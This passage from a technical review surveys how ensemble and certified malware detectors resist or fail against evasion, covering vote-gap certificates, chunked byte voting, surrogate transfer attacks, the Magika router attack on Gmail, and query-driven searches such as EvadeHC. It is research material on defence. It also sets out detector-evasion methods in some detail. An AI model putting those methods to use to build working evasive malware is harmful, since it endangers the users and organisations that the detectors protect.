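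For malware, the budget should be measured in blocks, and the defender must work out how many blocks each kind of edit can change. Putting features that change together in the same block helps, but some edits affect several blocks under any natural division. Suppose a defender gives each of Drebin's eight feature sets to a different ensemble member. Adding one call to a protected function can add a feature to the set of protected calls, another to the permissions the app uses and a third to the permissions it requests. Even if all eight members vote malicious, the certificate covers changes to at most three blocks, and this single edit could change that many.

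Grouping related features also conflicts with what makes the members accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend giving every member about the same amount of information. In their image experiments, the best method put neighbouring pixels in different blocks, because neighbours tend to contain the same information. Compared with random blocks, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on one dataset. Spreading related features across a malware detector's members might also make them more accurate, but each edit would then affect more members.

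### The cost in accuracy

Members with few features make more mistakes, and each wrong vote cancels a right one and reduces the gap. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the effect on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, none containing malware. For the tabular datasets, a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature or 15% of the true house price. The median guarantee in the table below is the largest number of features that an attacker can change with at least half of the test predictions guaranteed to stay correct. A wrong prediction counts as having no guarantee.

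| Task | Number of features | Smaller median guarantee | Accuracy | Larger median guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 1,024 | 10 | 75.0% | 13 | 62.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 96.1% | 12 | 87.2% |
| Temperatures | 128 | 1 | 85.3% | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6% | 3 | 65.5% |

Raising the guarantee for house prices from one feature to three reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points. The method still compared well with randomised ablation, the leading alternative. Randomised ablation hides a random selection of the features, classifies what remains, and repeats this up to 100,000 times to estimate the result of the vote. Its best median guarantee was one feature on each of the two tables, with accuracies of 75.2% and 67.2%, and this guarantee holds only with high probability.

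These guarantees cover few changes compared with the number that attackers of malware detectors make. Stokes and colleagues, for instance, let their attacker change 20 features. An ensemble needs at least 41 members, all correct before the attack, to withstand 20 changes in different blocks. If PDFrate's 202 features were split among 41 members, each would get about five. Drebin's 545,000 features would give each member more than 13,000, but nearly all of them are zero for any given app, so many members might have little evidence to use.

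### One vote for each part of the file

A detector can also divide the executable itself into chunks of equal length, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of the file, called a patch, can affect only the chunks that the patch overlaps. This method is called derandomised smoothing because it replaces the many random samples that other smoothing methods classify with a fixed set of chunks, all of which the detector can check.

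The budget is now a number of bytes in the file, so the defender doesn't have to translate edits into feature changes. The votes don't have to come from separately trained members, because the guarantee depends only on each vote using a different part of the file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses one neural network to classify every chunk.

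A patch of p bytes can overlap at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks of z bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk is for a patch that starts in the middle of one. As with features, each affected chunk can reduce the vote gap by two, so the malicious verdict is safe if the gap is at least 2Δ. (A tie counts as malicious here.)

Suppose a 100,000-byte program has 196 chunks of 512 bytes, and 180 of them are classified as malicious and 16 as benign. The gap is 164, so the patch can overlap up to 82 chunks and be up to 41,472 bytes long. Inserted material does less damage than a patch of the same size, because each new chunk adds a benign vote without removing a malicious one. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a gap of only Δ for insertions, which would allow about 83,000 bytes here.

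That smaller margin can be one vote too low. If the program's last chunk is only partly full, the first added bytes fill it and may flip its vote, which reduces the gap by two. For example, a program with three malicious votes and one benign vote has a gap of two, which meets the requirement for adding 512 bytes. But if those bytes flip the last chunk's vote from malicious to benign and also create a new benign chunk, benign wins by three votes to two. Gibert and colleagues pad the program's headers and sections to whole numbers of chunks, which prevents this if the new material starts on a chunk boundary. One vote makes little difference for a file with hundreds of chunks.

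*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. The resulting detector was 98.18% accurate on ordinary files, compared with 98.61% for MalConv alone, and had a certified accuracy of up to 53.97%, depending on what the attacker could do. The 98.18% and 53.97% may come from versions with different chunk sizes, since larger chunks give each vote more information but leave fewer votes to form a gap.

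Gibert and colleagues used about 39,000 benign and 38,000 malicious Windows programs of up to 1 MB, training on older files and testing on newer ones. With the MalConv network, accuracy on ordinary files was 96.1% with 512-byte chunks and 97.0% without chunks. Another network, AvastConv, lost more accuracy, falling from 98.7% to about 96%. The table gives the certified accuracy of the chunked MalConv version by size of change, measured as a share of the original file.

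| Size of the change | Overwriting one stretch | Inserting new material |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These budgets are far larger than those for feature partitions, and accuracy falls much less. A program may contain hundreds or thousands of chunks, so the vote can be right even if many chunks are hard to classify. Small programs benefit less. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, and a patch that overlaps two of them can reverse even a unanimous vote.

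### Scattered edits and unlimited additions

The large budgets apply only to changes in one place. A two-byte edit across the boundary between two chunks affects both. In the 196-chunk example, 41 such edits, or 82 bytes in all, use up the same allowance as one patch of 41,472 bytes. The certificate gives little protection against an attacker who rewrites instructions throughout the program, and none against one who encrypts the whole file. In tests by Saha and colleagues, their detector resisted some instruction-rewriting attacks better than MalConv, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that result.

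Random deletion can guarantee robustness to scattered edits, but only when they change few bytes. Gibert and colleagues cite RS-Del, a 2023 method that classifies many copies of a file, each with different bytes deleted. Its certified accuracy was 91% against any combination of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes totalling up to 128.

Attackers can also add more material than the certificate covers. If the original program has 196 chunks and all of them are classified as malicious, adding 197 chunks that the network considers benign reverses the vote. An attacker can try this with code copied from ordinary software, without having the model or querying it. In tests by Gibert and colleagues, detection fell sharply once the added code was at least as large as the original program. They argue that the defence still forces attackers to add far more than the few hundred bytes that can evade an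 undefended network. This may be only a small inconvenience for an attacker who can double a file's size without breaking it.

A defender could instead flag any file with at least ten malicious chunks, however many benign ones it has. Added material could not cancel those votes, but large benign files would cause false alarms. If the network wrongly flagged 1% of benign chunks, a benign 1 MB program with 2,048 chunks would get about 20 malicious votes. A malicious program of 4,000 bytes has only eight chunks, so this rule would never flag it.

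### Certifying groups of features

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) return to features and try to account for the links between them. They describe each Windows program with 2,381 features, which they divide into groups of about 50 features that tend to vary together. At test time, the detector makes 50 copies of the feature vector, and in each copy it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the remaining features. A single model, trained on malware altered in the same way, classifies every copy, and the detector takes the majority verdict. The defence is meant for attackers who use a metamorphic engine, a program that rewrites malware's instructions while preserving what they do.

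The vote-counting argument used for feature partitions would give this detector no guarantee against a change to even one group. Each group remains in 80% of the copies, so changing it can affect about 40 of the 50 votes. The argument only works if the detector hides most of the features in each copy, which is why randomised ablation and feature partitions both lose accuracy.

Giri and colleagues base their certificate on the winning label's share of the votes and the Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a sample. If all 50 copies receive the same label, for example, the 95% interval puts that label's share among all possible copies at 93% or more. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling only 50 copies of the file the detector received. It doesn't by itself limit how much the share could fall after an attacker changes the file, so a guarantee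 against evasion also needs an argument about how far a permitted change can move the vote.

### What queries can and cannot find

A certificate covers every possible change within its budget, so it holds however many queries the attacker makes, even if they have a complete copy of the model. Ensembles that rely on hidden weights or on attacks failing to transfer can't offer this guarantee.

Gibert and colleagues tested their defence against a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the added bytes and kept the versions with the best scores from the detector. The search ran for up to 50 steps with ten candidates at a time. In the strongest test, which combined several ways of inserting material, MalConv alone detected 33.0% of 500 malicious programs. The version with 512-byte chunks detected 85.2%, and its certificates had guaranteed detection of 81.6%.

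The guarantee is weaker if the detector draws new random copies for every submission. Suppose the detector would classify 60% of all possible copies of an altered file as malicious. A vote among 50 random copies would come out benign about 6% of the time, so an attacker could sometimes succeed by sending the same file again. Feature partitions and fixed chunks avoid this problem because the same file always gets the same votes.

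Queries can still help an attacker choose which file to attack. A detector that returns the share of malicious votes reveals the vote gap, and therefore roughly how many blocks or chunks the attacker must change. Someone with many malicious programs could submit them all and pick the one with the smallest gap, or one that the detector already misses. The attacker may need only one program to evade detection, and a certified accuracy of 81.6% leaves nearly one program in five without a guarantee.

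## How far does an attacker get without querying the detector?

An attacker who never sees a detector's output has to prepare the whole attack in advance. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes a transfer attack by someone who knows the target's features but not its training data or learning algorithm. The attacker first collects malicious and benign files similar to the target's training data and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then computes the gradient of the surrogate's score, which is how fast the score changes with each feature, and uses gradient descent to lower the score, returning after each step to the nearest feature vector that the file allows. Finally, the attacker submits the altered file to the target.

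An attacker who has the target's own model can stop as soon as the label flips, but one working with a surrogate should keep modifying the file, because the two models have slightly different decision boundaries. Suppose both models flag files that score above 0, and their scores for the same file usually differ by less than 1. A file that scores −0.1 on the surrogate may well score above 0 on the target, but one that scores −2 almost certainly won't. Demontis and colleagues therefore lower the surrogate's score as far as the permitted changes allow, instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

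### What makes an attack transfer?

Suppose the attacker moves a file's features a distance ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. If the target's gradient stays roughly constant over that distance, the target's score falls by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With ‖g‖ = 2 and ε = 1.5, an attacker who has the target's own gradient lowers its score by 3. A surrogate with cos θ = 0.8 gives a fall of 2.4, and one with cos θ = 0.2 gives only 0.6.

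The length of the gradient depends only on the target. A detector whose score changes steeply is easy to evade with or without a surrogate, and Demontis and colleagues note that regularisation can make the score flatter. A flatter score may also explain why Li and Li's adversarially trained ensemble resisted transfer attacks so well, even though the surrogates used the same features.

How well an attack transfers from a surrogate model to the target depends on what the two models have in common. If the surrogate relies on features that the target ignores, changing them achieves nothing. Similar training data helps the attacker because it leads both models to give weight to the same features. Against PDFrate, for example, the Mimicus imitation attack worked best when the attacker had the features, the training data and the algorithm.

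Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models usually make better surrogates, because their scores are smoother. A complex model's score can have dips that come from accidents of its training data. An attack that ends in one of these dips may fail even against the same kind of model trained on other files. Averaging many models also smooths the score, so an ensemble might be a good surrogate, particularly for another ensemble.

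### Is an ensemble easier to imitate?

*Gradient Correlation* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2018) tested whether an ensemble is easier to imitate than a single classifier. Earlier work had found ensembles more robust against attackers who knew the whole model, because the ensembles' weights were more even. Zhang and colleagues argued that averaging also makes an ensemble depend less on the particular files used to train it. Two ensembles trained on different files should then resemble each other more than two single classifiers would, so an attacker could imitate a target ensemble with less data.

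They measured the resemblance with a quantity called gradient correlation. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the absolute values of the target's gradient for its n features, from largest to smallest. The attacker doesn't know this order and uses the surrogate's ranking of the features instead. Let g′ᵢ be the absolute value of the target's gradient for the feature that the surrogate ranks in place i. Then

C(k) = (g′₁ + … + g′ₖ) / (g₁ + … + gₖ)

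GC = (C(1) + C(2) + … + C(n)) / n

C(k) is the effect on the target of changing the surrogate's top k features, divided by the effect of changing the target's own top k. A follow-up from the same group, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024), gives an example with five features. The target's three largest gradients are 4, 3 and 2, but the surrogate's first three choices have gradients of 3, 1 and 2 on the target. C is therefore 3/4 after one change, 4/7 after two and 6/9 after three.

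The follow-up also corrects GC, which originally averaged over all n features even though an attacker may change only a few. If the surrogate and the target use the same features, C(n) is always 1, however poorly the surrogate ranks them, which raises the average. The corrected version uses only C(l), where l is the number of features the attacker has to change. Both versions ignore the gradient's sign, so a correctly ranked feature counts in full even if the surrogate would have the attacker change it in the wrong direction.

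In the 2018 experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared single SVMs with ensembles of 100 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. They tested both linear and nonlinear versions and averaged the results over 30 runs. The attacker knew the features and the learning method, and so used a single SVM as the surrogate for a single SVM and an ensemble as the surrogate for an ensemble. In one scenario, the attacker trained the surrogates on between 10% and 100% of the target's training data, and in the other, on a separate set of files.

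The first task was spam filtering with 4,130 emails, divided about equally into training data for the target, separate data for the surrogate, and test data. The features recorded whether each of 200 words was present. The attacker changed words in the order of the surrogate's ranking until the target labelled the email legitimate. The ensembles took more changes to evade than the single SVMs when the attacker had more than about 30% of the target's training data, and fewer when the attacker had less. They also took fewer when the attacker used any amount of the separate data instead.

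The ensembles had the higher gradient correlation throughout, even where they were harder to evade, so how well the surrogate imitates the target can't be the only factor. More even weights probably increase the number of changes an attacker needs, while better imitation reduces the number wasted. Suppose an attacker who knows the exact weights needs 10 changes to evade a single SVM and 14 to evade an ensemble. If, with a poor surrogate, only half the changes help against the single SVM but 80% help against the ensemble, the attacker needs 20 changes for the single SVM and 17.5 for the ensemble, which is now easier to evade. The follow-up supports this explanation, because on the same emails the ensembles were harder to evade than single SVMs when the attacker knew all the parameters.

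The second task used 1,000 PDFs, again divided into three parts, and the features recorded whether each of 114 keywords was present. The attacker could only add keywords. Evading an ensemble took nearly the same number of changes as evading a single SVM, though it tended to take fewer when the attacker had little of the training data. The ensembles also had higher gradient correlation, and this difference was clearer. The malware results are therefore also evidence that ensembles are easier to evade, but much weaker evidence than the spam results.

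Ensembles that took a majority vote and ensembles that averaged their members' scores performed similarly in both tasks. The attacker used the gradient of the members' average score against both kinds of ensemble.

These experiments changed only feature vectors, and the "separate" data came from the same collection as the target's training data. A real attacker's files would probably differ more from the target's, which should make any surrogate less accurate. The follow-up found the same pattern for spam and again only a narrow gap for PDFs, but it reused the data and set-up, so it isn't independent confirmation.

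Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attack built on a single surrogate against an ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou's GD-KDE experiment partly fills this gap, because it tested an attack designed for one SVM against ensembles of 100 classifiers. If the best of those ensembles had not been able to label documents "uncertain", 199 of the 200 attack documents would have evaded it.

### Do attacks transfer between unlike detectors?

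All these surrogates used the same features as their targets. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues instead tested three Windows detectors with little in common: MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes; a random forest trained on EMBER features, a standard set of measurements computed from a program; and ssdeep, which condenses a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known malware. They used an automated tool to rewrite programs to evade one detector, then ran all three on the results. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught before and after rewriting.

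| Detector attacked | MalConv | EMBER forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| EMBER forest | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

Each attack mainly harmed the detector it targeted. The largest drop for any other detector was ten percentage points, for the EMBER forest on programs rewritten to evade ssdeep. The starting figures differ between rows because the tool could not process every program for every target.

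The experiment probably understates how well a determined attacker could do. The rewriting tool stopped once the targeted detector made a mistake, whereas an attacker relying on transfer would keep going. The attack on the EMBER forest was also weak. It only reduced the share of malware the forest caught from 60.1% to 46.3%, so it provides little evidence about transfer. ssdeep's 100% does not measure how well it detects new malware, because its database contained the original versions of the same programs.

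Salman and colleagues also combined the detectors by majority vote and tested them on 606 malicious and 101 benign programs that the tool had processed for all three targets. The ensemble caught 94.4% of the unaltered malware. It caught 94.7% after the attack on the EMBER forest, 76.4% after the attack on MalConv and 54.3% after the attack on ssdeep. The ssdeep attack hardly changed the other two detectors' results, but once ssdeep was fooled, both of them had to detect a program for the ensemble to catch it. MalConv caught 76% of these programs and the forest 66%, so at least one of them often missed. An attack that fools only the strongest of three detectors can therefore still evade a majority vote.

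Flagging a program if any one detector classified it as malicious kept detection above 98% under every attack. But this rule also flagged 39.6% of the unaltered benign programs, mostly because of the EMBER forest.

On VirusTotal, noticeably fewer scanners flagged the rewritten malware than the originals, although most of it was still flagged by at least half of the scanners. Attacks on one detector therefore had some effect on others.

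In *Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues kept the features and training data the same and varied the learning algorithm. They used 10,000 of Drebin's features and let the attacker only add features. They measured what share of the attacks that fooled a surrogate also fooled the target. When the target was a neural network and the attacker could use only 1% of the modifiable features, 4% to 27% of the attacks transferred, depending on the surrogate. When the attacker could use 4% of the features, 91% to 96% transferred. Most of these surrogates were linear models, so the attacker didn't need to know the target's algorithm.

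Transfer in the other direction was much less successful. Hu and colleagues attacked single linear models using surrogates that combined a neural network with linear models. With 6% of the features available, only 12% to 40% of the attacks transferred, even though some of the surrogates included a model of the target's own type. When the target was the neural network, 96% of attacks transferred from a surrogate made of three linear models, but only 55% did when the surrogate also included a neural network. Hu and colleagues attribute these results to the surrogate's complexity, in line with Demontis and colleagues' finding. Combining models does not help the attacker if it makes the surrogate more irregular.

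Hu and colleagues designed an attack that spreads its influence more evenly over the features, much as defenders spread a classifier's weight, so that success doesn't depend on a few features that another model may ignore. With enough features available, the attack raised the transfer rate to between 95% and 98%. With few available, it did worse than the ordinary attack because it couldn't concentrate on the most influential ones.

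Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what the surrogate shared with the target. Zhang and colleagues' surrogates had the same features and learning method, and imitated ensembles well. Hu and colleagues' surrogates had the same features but often a different method, and their success varied widely. Salman and colleagues' detectors differed in both, and attacks transferred poorly. Because the three studies used different attacks and file types, comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. But they suggest that a defender gains more from ensemble members that use different kinds of evidence than from many members trained on random subsets of the same features.

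That advantage may shrink if the attacker knows what kinds of evidence the members use. The attacker could then train a surrogate for each kind and look for one set of changes that gets the file past most of them. Salman and colleagues left this attack for future work but expect it to require larger changes, which might make the file easier to recognise as altered.

### When one model chooses the detector

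Large services may also use different classifiers for different types of file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied such an arrangement in Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. A fast scan first looks for known signatures. File-type tools, including a neural network called Magika, then send the attachment to a scanner for its type, such as PDFs or Windows programs, so Gmail doesn't have to run every scanner on every file. Like an ensemble, the pipeline divides the work among several classifiers, but it isn't one because the scanners don't vote on each file.

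Fooling the router in a routed pipeline can keep a file away from the only scanner that would detect it, whereas fooling one member of a voting ensemble changes only one vote. Suppose the right scanner catches 99% of malware and the wrong one catches 5%. If the router is right 99.5% of the time, the pipeline catches about 98.5%. If an attacker reduces the router's accuracy to 10%, the pipeline catches only 14.4% with the same scanners (0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 5%), and improving them would do little to help.

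Google had released Magika as open source, and Gmail used the same trained parameters, so Nasr and colleagues could mount a white-box attack on the router without querying Gmail. They tested seven common file formats and kept the altered files valid. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. The PDF had to get past other file-type checks as well, so the 90% success rate against Magika can't be taken as the rate at which malware would get through Gmail.

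Nasr and colleagues then tested whether keeping the production model private would help. They trained a second copy of Magika with different random choices and used it as a surrogate. With ten bytes changed, 35% of the attacks built on the surrogate also fooled the private model, while the white-box attack succeeded 90% of the time. But when the attacker trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack. Each copy has its own accidental weaknesses, so a change that fools many copies is more likely to exploit a weakness that the private model shares.

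Other differences between the public and private models had similar limits. Changing the network's design, or secretly changing which parts of the file it read, reduced transfer from a single surrogate but not from a large enough collection of them. Training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's directly targets the angle θ, but an attacker could largely overcome this by training several surrogates in the same way. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training allowed 10 changed bytes, and below 90% when it allowed 15.

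The defence that worked best scrambles the router's input with a secret key before it reaches the neural network. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds made the patterns too hard for the network to learn. An attacker without the key can train surrogates only on differently scrambled input, so the surrogates' gradients poorly predict the private model's. Even with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed the defence in Gmail.

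A 20% success rate may still be worthwhile for an attacker who sends malware to thousands of people, and attackers can often change far more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that large numbers of random changes could also fool the defended router. They acknowledge that an attacker could still get past it by obtaining the key and the model, or by running a large search using the deployed system's answers.

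## What changes when the attacker can query the deployed detector?

The detector returns a single result for each file, however the defender divides the features among the ensemble's members. An attacker with query access can change a file, submit it, and use the result to choose the next change, without knowing how many members there are or which features each one uses. How quickly the attack works depends partly on whether the result is a score or only a label.

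### Winning votes one at a time

Suppose the earlier ensemble of 11 members, each with its own block of features, gives a malicious file nine malicious votes and two benign ones. The attacker has to change four votes from malicious to benign, and has a list of 80 possible changes to the file, each confined to one block. Four of these would each change a different member's vote to benign, and the other 76 wouldn't affect any vote.

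If the detector returns the share of malicious votes, the attacker can try the changes one at a time. The share stays at 82% until the first useful change lowers it to 73%. The attacker keeps every change that lowers the share, and finds all four useful ones after at most 80 queries.

If the detector returns only a label, no single change has a visible effect, because at least eight members still vote malicious. Even three useful changes together leave the label unchanged. There are about 1.58 million ways to choose four changes from 80, and only one flips the label.

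The attacker can get around this by starting with all 80 changes applied. That version of the file gets six benign votes and five malicious ones, so the detector labels it benign. The attacker then undoes the changes one at a time, restoring any whose removal brings back the malicious majority. After 80 more queries, only the four useful changes are left. When the vote is this close, a single vote decides the label, so the attacker learns as much from the label as they would from the score.

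The attacker has to work back from the heavily changed version because it is often unusable. It may no longer work as malware, or it may be an ordinary benign file that the attacker started from.

Real changes interact more than these do. In an ensemble with feature bagging, a change may win one member's vote and lose another's. With a partition, a change confined to one block can't lose votes already won in other blocks, which makes the search more orderly. Having many members can also help an attacker who sees the score, because the score then reveals smaller steps of progress. The vote share moves in steps of about nine percentage points with 11 members, but 0.1 percentage points with PDFrate's 1,000 trees.

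The vote-gap certificate for this file still covers changes to three blocks. Queries help the attacker find a four-block change that evades the detector, if one exists.

### Is a majority vote harder to probe?

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, used a simple counting model to compare how easily an attacker can probe different detectors. Each file is described by N yes-or-no features. The training data contain one benign file with all the features and one malicious file with none, so any one feature is enough to separate them. The attacker submits random combinations of features and sees only the labels.

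| Detector | Calls a file benign if it has | Chance that a random probe passes | With 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | One particular feature | 1/2 | 50% |
| Majority vote with feature bagging | More than half the features | 1/2 | 50% |
| Tight boundary around the benign data | All the features | 1/2ᴺ | 0.05% |
| Tight boundary around the malicious data | At least one feature | 1 − 1/2ᴺ | 99.95% |

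The result for the majority vote follows from symmetry. With 11 features, as many combinations have six or more features as have five or fewer. (If N is even and ties count as malicious, the chance is somewhat below half.) By this measure, a vote that uses every feature is as easy to probe as a model that uses only one.

This measure suits what Sethi and colleagues call an indiscriminate attack, in which the attacker will settle for any input that the detector accepts. But a malware author needs to keep a particular malicious program working. In the model, the malware author starts with none of the 11 features and can add them in random order, checking the label each time. The label flips after six additions on average for the simple model and after exactly six for the majority vote.

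The attacker facing the simple model knows that only the last feature added mattered and can discard the rest, while the attacker facing the majority vote needs all six. In this setup, the ensemble forces the attacker to change more of the file but not to send more queries.

Sethi and colleagues also tested an attack called Anchor Points, which submits probes, records which ones the detector accepts, and generates new attack inputs from those. They ran it against a single linear SVM and an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. The five datasets covered artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing websites, and two pairs of handwritten digits. At least 92% of the attack inputs got past the ensemble on every dataset, and the success rates against the ensemble and the single SVM differed by about one percentage point on average.

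A detector that drew a tight boundary around the benign data was sometimes much harder to probe. On artificial data with ten features, it accepted 4% of the attack inputs, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier, but on the mouse data it accepted 88%. Sethi and colleagues couldn't train an accurate detector of this kind on the phishing or digit data.

None of these datasets contained malware, and the attacker didn't have to preserve any functionality when changing an input. The experiments support the claim that feature bagging does little to stop an attacker from learning which inputs a detector accepts, but they don't show how hard it is to use that knowledge to make working malware.

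### Searching with a score

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested evasion with query access on real PDF malware in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. They assumed an attacker who could submit unlimited files and see the score for each, but had only a rough idea of the classifier's features. The public PDFrate website offered this kind of access at the time.

Their method is a genetic search that starts with a malicious document and creates a population of randomly altered versions. The target detector scores each version, and a separate program, called an oracle, runs it to check whether it is still malicious. The search ends when a version evades the detector and still works. Otherwise, the method discards the versions that no longer work, keeps those with the most promising scores, alters them again and repeats the process. It also records sequences of changes that have worked and tries them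 early on other documents.

One target was an open copy of PDFrate with 1,000 trees. It used the 135 features described in PDFrate's documentation and classified a document as malicious if more than half the trees voted that way. The other was Hidost, a single SVM that uses 6,087 features of a document's internal structure. Hidost's developers had designed it to resist evasion. In their own test of what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation attack, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

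The search evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious documents, and the oracle confirmed that the altered versions still behaved maliciously. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) reports that the search ran for about a week against PDFrate and two days against Hidost, which averages about 20 minutes per document for PDFrate's forest and six for Hidost's single SVM. The forest may have taken longer because it was harder to evade, but running time also depends on how long each detector takes to score a file and how the researchers set up the search.

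The same kind of forest had held up better against some attackers without queries, especially when Smutz and Stavrou added the uncertain outcome. Xu and colleagues attacked a forest without that outcome, so their search could stop as soon as fewer than half the trees voted malicious. With the uncertain outcome at its usual setting, they would have had to bring the malicious vote down to 25% to get a benign verdict. They could still have used the score to see whether each change helped, but we can't tell from the experiment how many documents would have reached 25%.

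The 100% result also applies only to documents that the researchers' tools could take apart and rebuild without breaking them. The researchers had to leave out the rest, but an attacker with better tools might be able to use more documents.

Xu and colleagues blamed the detectors' features. Both detectors relied partly on superficial differences between the malicious and benign training files, which an attacker can change without affecting the malicious behaviour. Dividing such features among more ensemble members doesn't make them harder to change. Hidost had a much larger feature set and used a different algorithm but still failed, which fits this explanation.

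*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that gradient attacks such as GD-KDE don't produce actual PDFs. A query-based search alters the document before the detector scores it, so the score already reflects any side effects of the change.

Later searches also account for the size of the change. GAMMA, Demetrio and colleagues' 2021 attack on Windows detectors, balances evasion against the amount of benign material it adds (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, *Learning to Look Benign*, 2026).

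### Searching with labels alone

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) showed in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* that an attacker can construct a substitute for a hidden detector score. Xu and colleagues had suggested that hiding the score would be enough to stop their own attack. The 2017 paper's example is an attacker who emails malicious attachments to their own account and sees only whether each one arrives. Its method, EvadeHC, uses the detector's labels, a tester that runs each file to see if it's still malicious, and a program that makes random changes.

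EvadeHC makes a long series of random changes to the malicious file, typically 50 to 80. At some point in the series, the file stops working as malware. At some point, too, the detector starts to accept it. If m is the number of changes before the file stops working and r is the number before the detector accepts it, then

score = m − r

If the score is positive, the detector began to accept the file while the file still worked, so the attack succeeded. Otherwise, a score closer to zero means the series came closer to succeeding. Suppose one series breaks the file after 20 changes and gets it accepted after 35, for a score of −15. Another breaks it after 22 changes and gets it accepted after 26, for a score of −4. The second is more promising, so EvadeHC goes back to a working version of the file from partway through that series and starts several new series from there. It keeps the best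 of these and repeats the process.

EvadeHC finds m and r by binary search. It checks the middle version in the series, then the middle of whichever half must contain the switch, and so on, so a series of 60 versions takes about six checks. This relies on the assumption that once the detector accepts a file, further random changes won't make it reject the file again, and that a broken file won't start working again. An improved search compares all the series together, so it needs even fewer queries to the detector.

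An attacker could roughly estimate an ensemble's hidden vote by counting the random changes needed to flip a file's label to benign. A file with six malicious votes out of 11 will usually need fewer changes than one with nine. Counting them takes extra queries, but the detector doesn't have to reveal the vote share.

Dang and colleagues tested EvadeHC on PDFrate and Hidost, with the same 500 documents Xu and colleagues used. It evaded both detectors every time, and tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, confirmed that the modified documents still showed the expected malicious behaviour. EvadeHC needed up to 80 times less computation than a random search. It also outperformed Xu and colleagues' method, even though that method had access to the detectors' scores.

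Dang and colleagues give two reasons for this surprising result. First, EvadeHC uses the tester to estimate how close a file is to breaking, whereas the earlier search used only the detector's score. Second, if a detector can be fooled, its score is not a reliable measure of how malicious a file is. Because the comparison is between two whole search methods, it doesn't show that a label is more useful than a score. An attacker with a score could use it in EvadeHC too.

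EvadeHC was also tested against stricter detectors, which required files to have lower scores to pass. With Hidost's threshold lowered from 0 to −0.75 and a limit of 2,500 queries per document, EvadeHC succeeded 62% of the time and the random baseline 8%. The stricter threshold made evasion harder but also caused more false alarms. Smutz and Stavrou's uncertain outcome has a similar effect on the attacker. However, Hidost isn't an ensemble, so we can't assume the 62% rate applies to PDFrate.

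EvadeHC works because the amount of alteration that stops a file from working as malware is only loosely related to the amount that gets it past the detector. Dang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the two across 500 altered versions of one malicious document. If the detector responded only to what makes a file malicious, it would accept the file only once the file had stopped working as malware, and EvadeHC would fail.

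The search also needs partial progress to measure. Dang and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which every version that hasn't yet flipped is in the same hidden state. All the candidates then have the same chance of success, so EvadeHC can do no better than random search. A majority vote is far from this case because a file with six malicious votes is closer to evasion than one with nine, even though both have the same label.

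These two PDF experiments provide strong evidence that the attacks produce working malware, because the researchers ran the files. But both experiments are old and used the same malware archive and detectors that were already public in 2016, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often the attacks would evade current commercial products.

### Learning to imitate the detector from its answers

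An attacker can also use queries to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the detector, by submitting a collection of files and training on the detector's outputs. Because these outputs include the detector's errors, the surrogate can learn those errors as well as how to recognise malware, which it could not do from the true labels alone. The attacker can then develop evasive files against the surrogate for as long as they like without querying the detector again.

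Sethi and colleagues used this idea to make their Anchor Points attack harder to notice. After the probing stage, the attacker trained an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs on the probes and their labels, giving each SVM a random half of the features. The attacker then discarded every probe on which fewer than 90% of the SVMs agreed, and generated new attack inputs from the rest.

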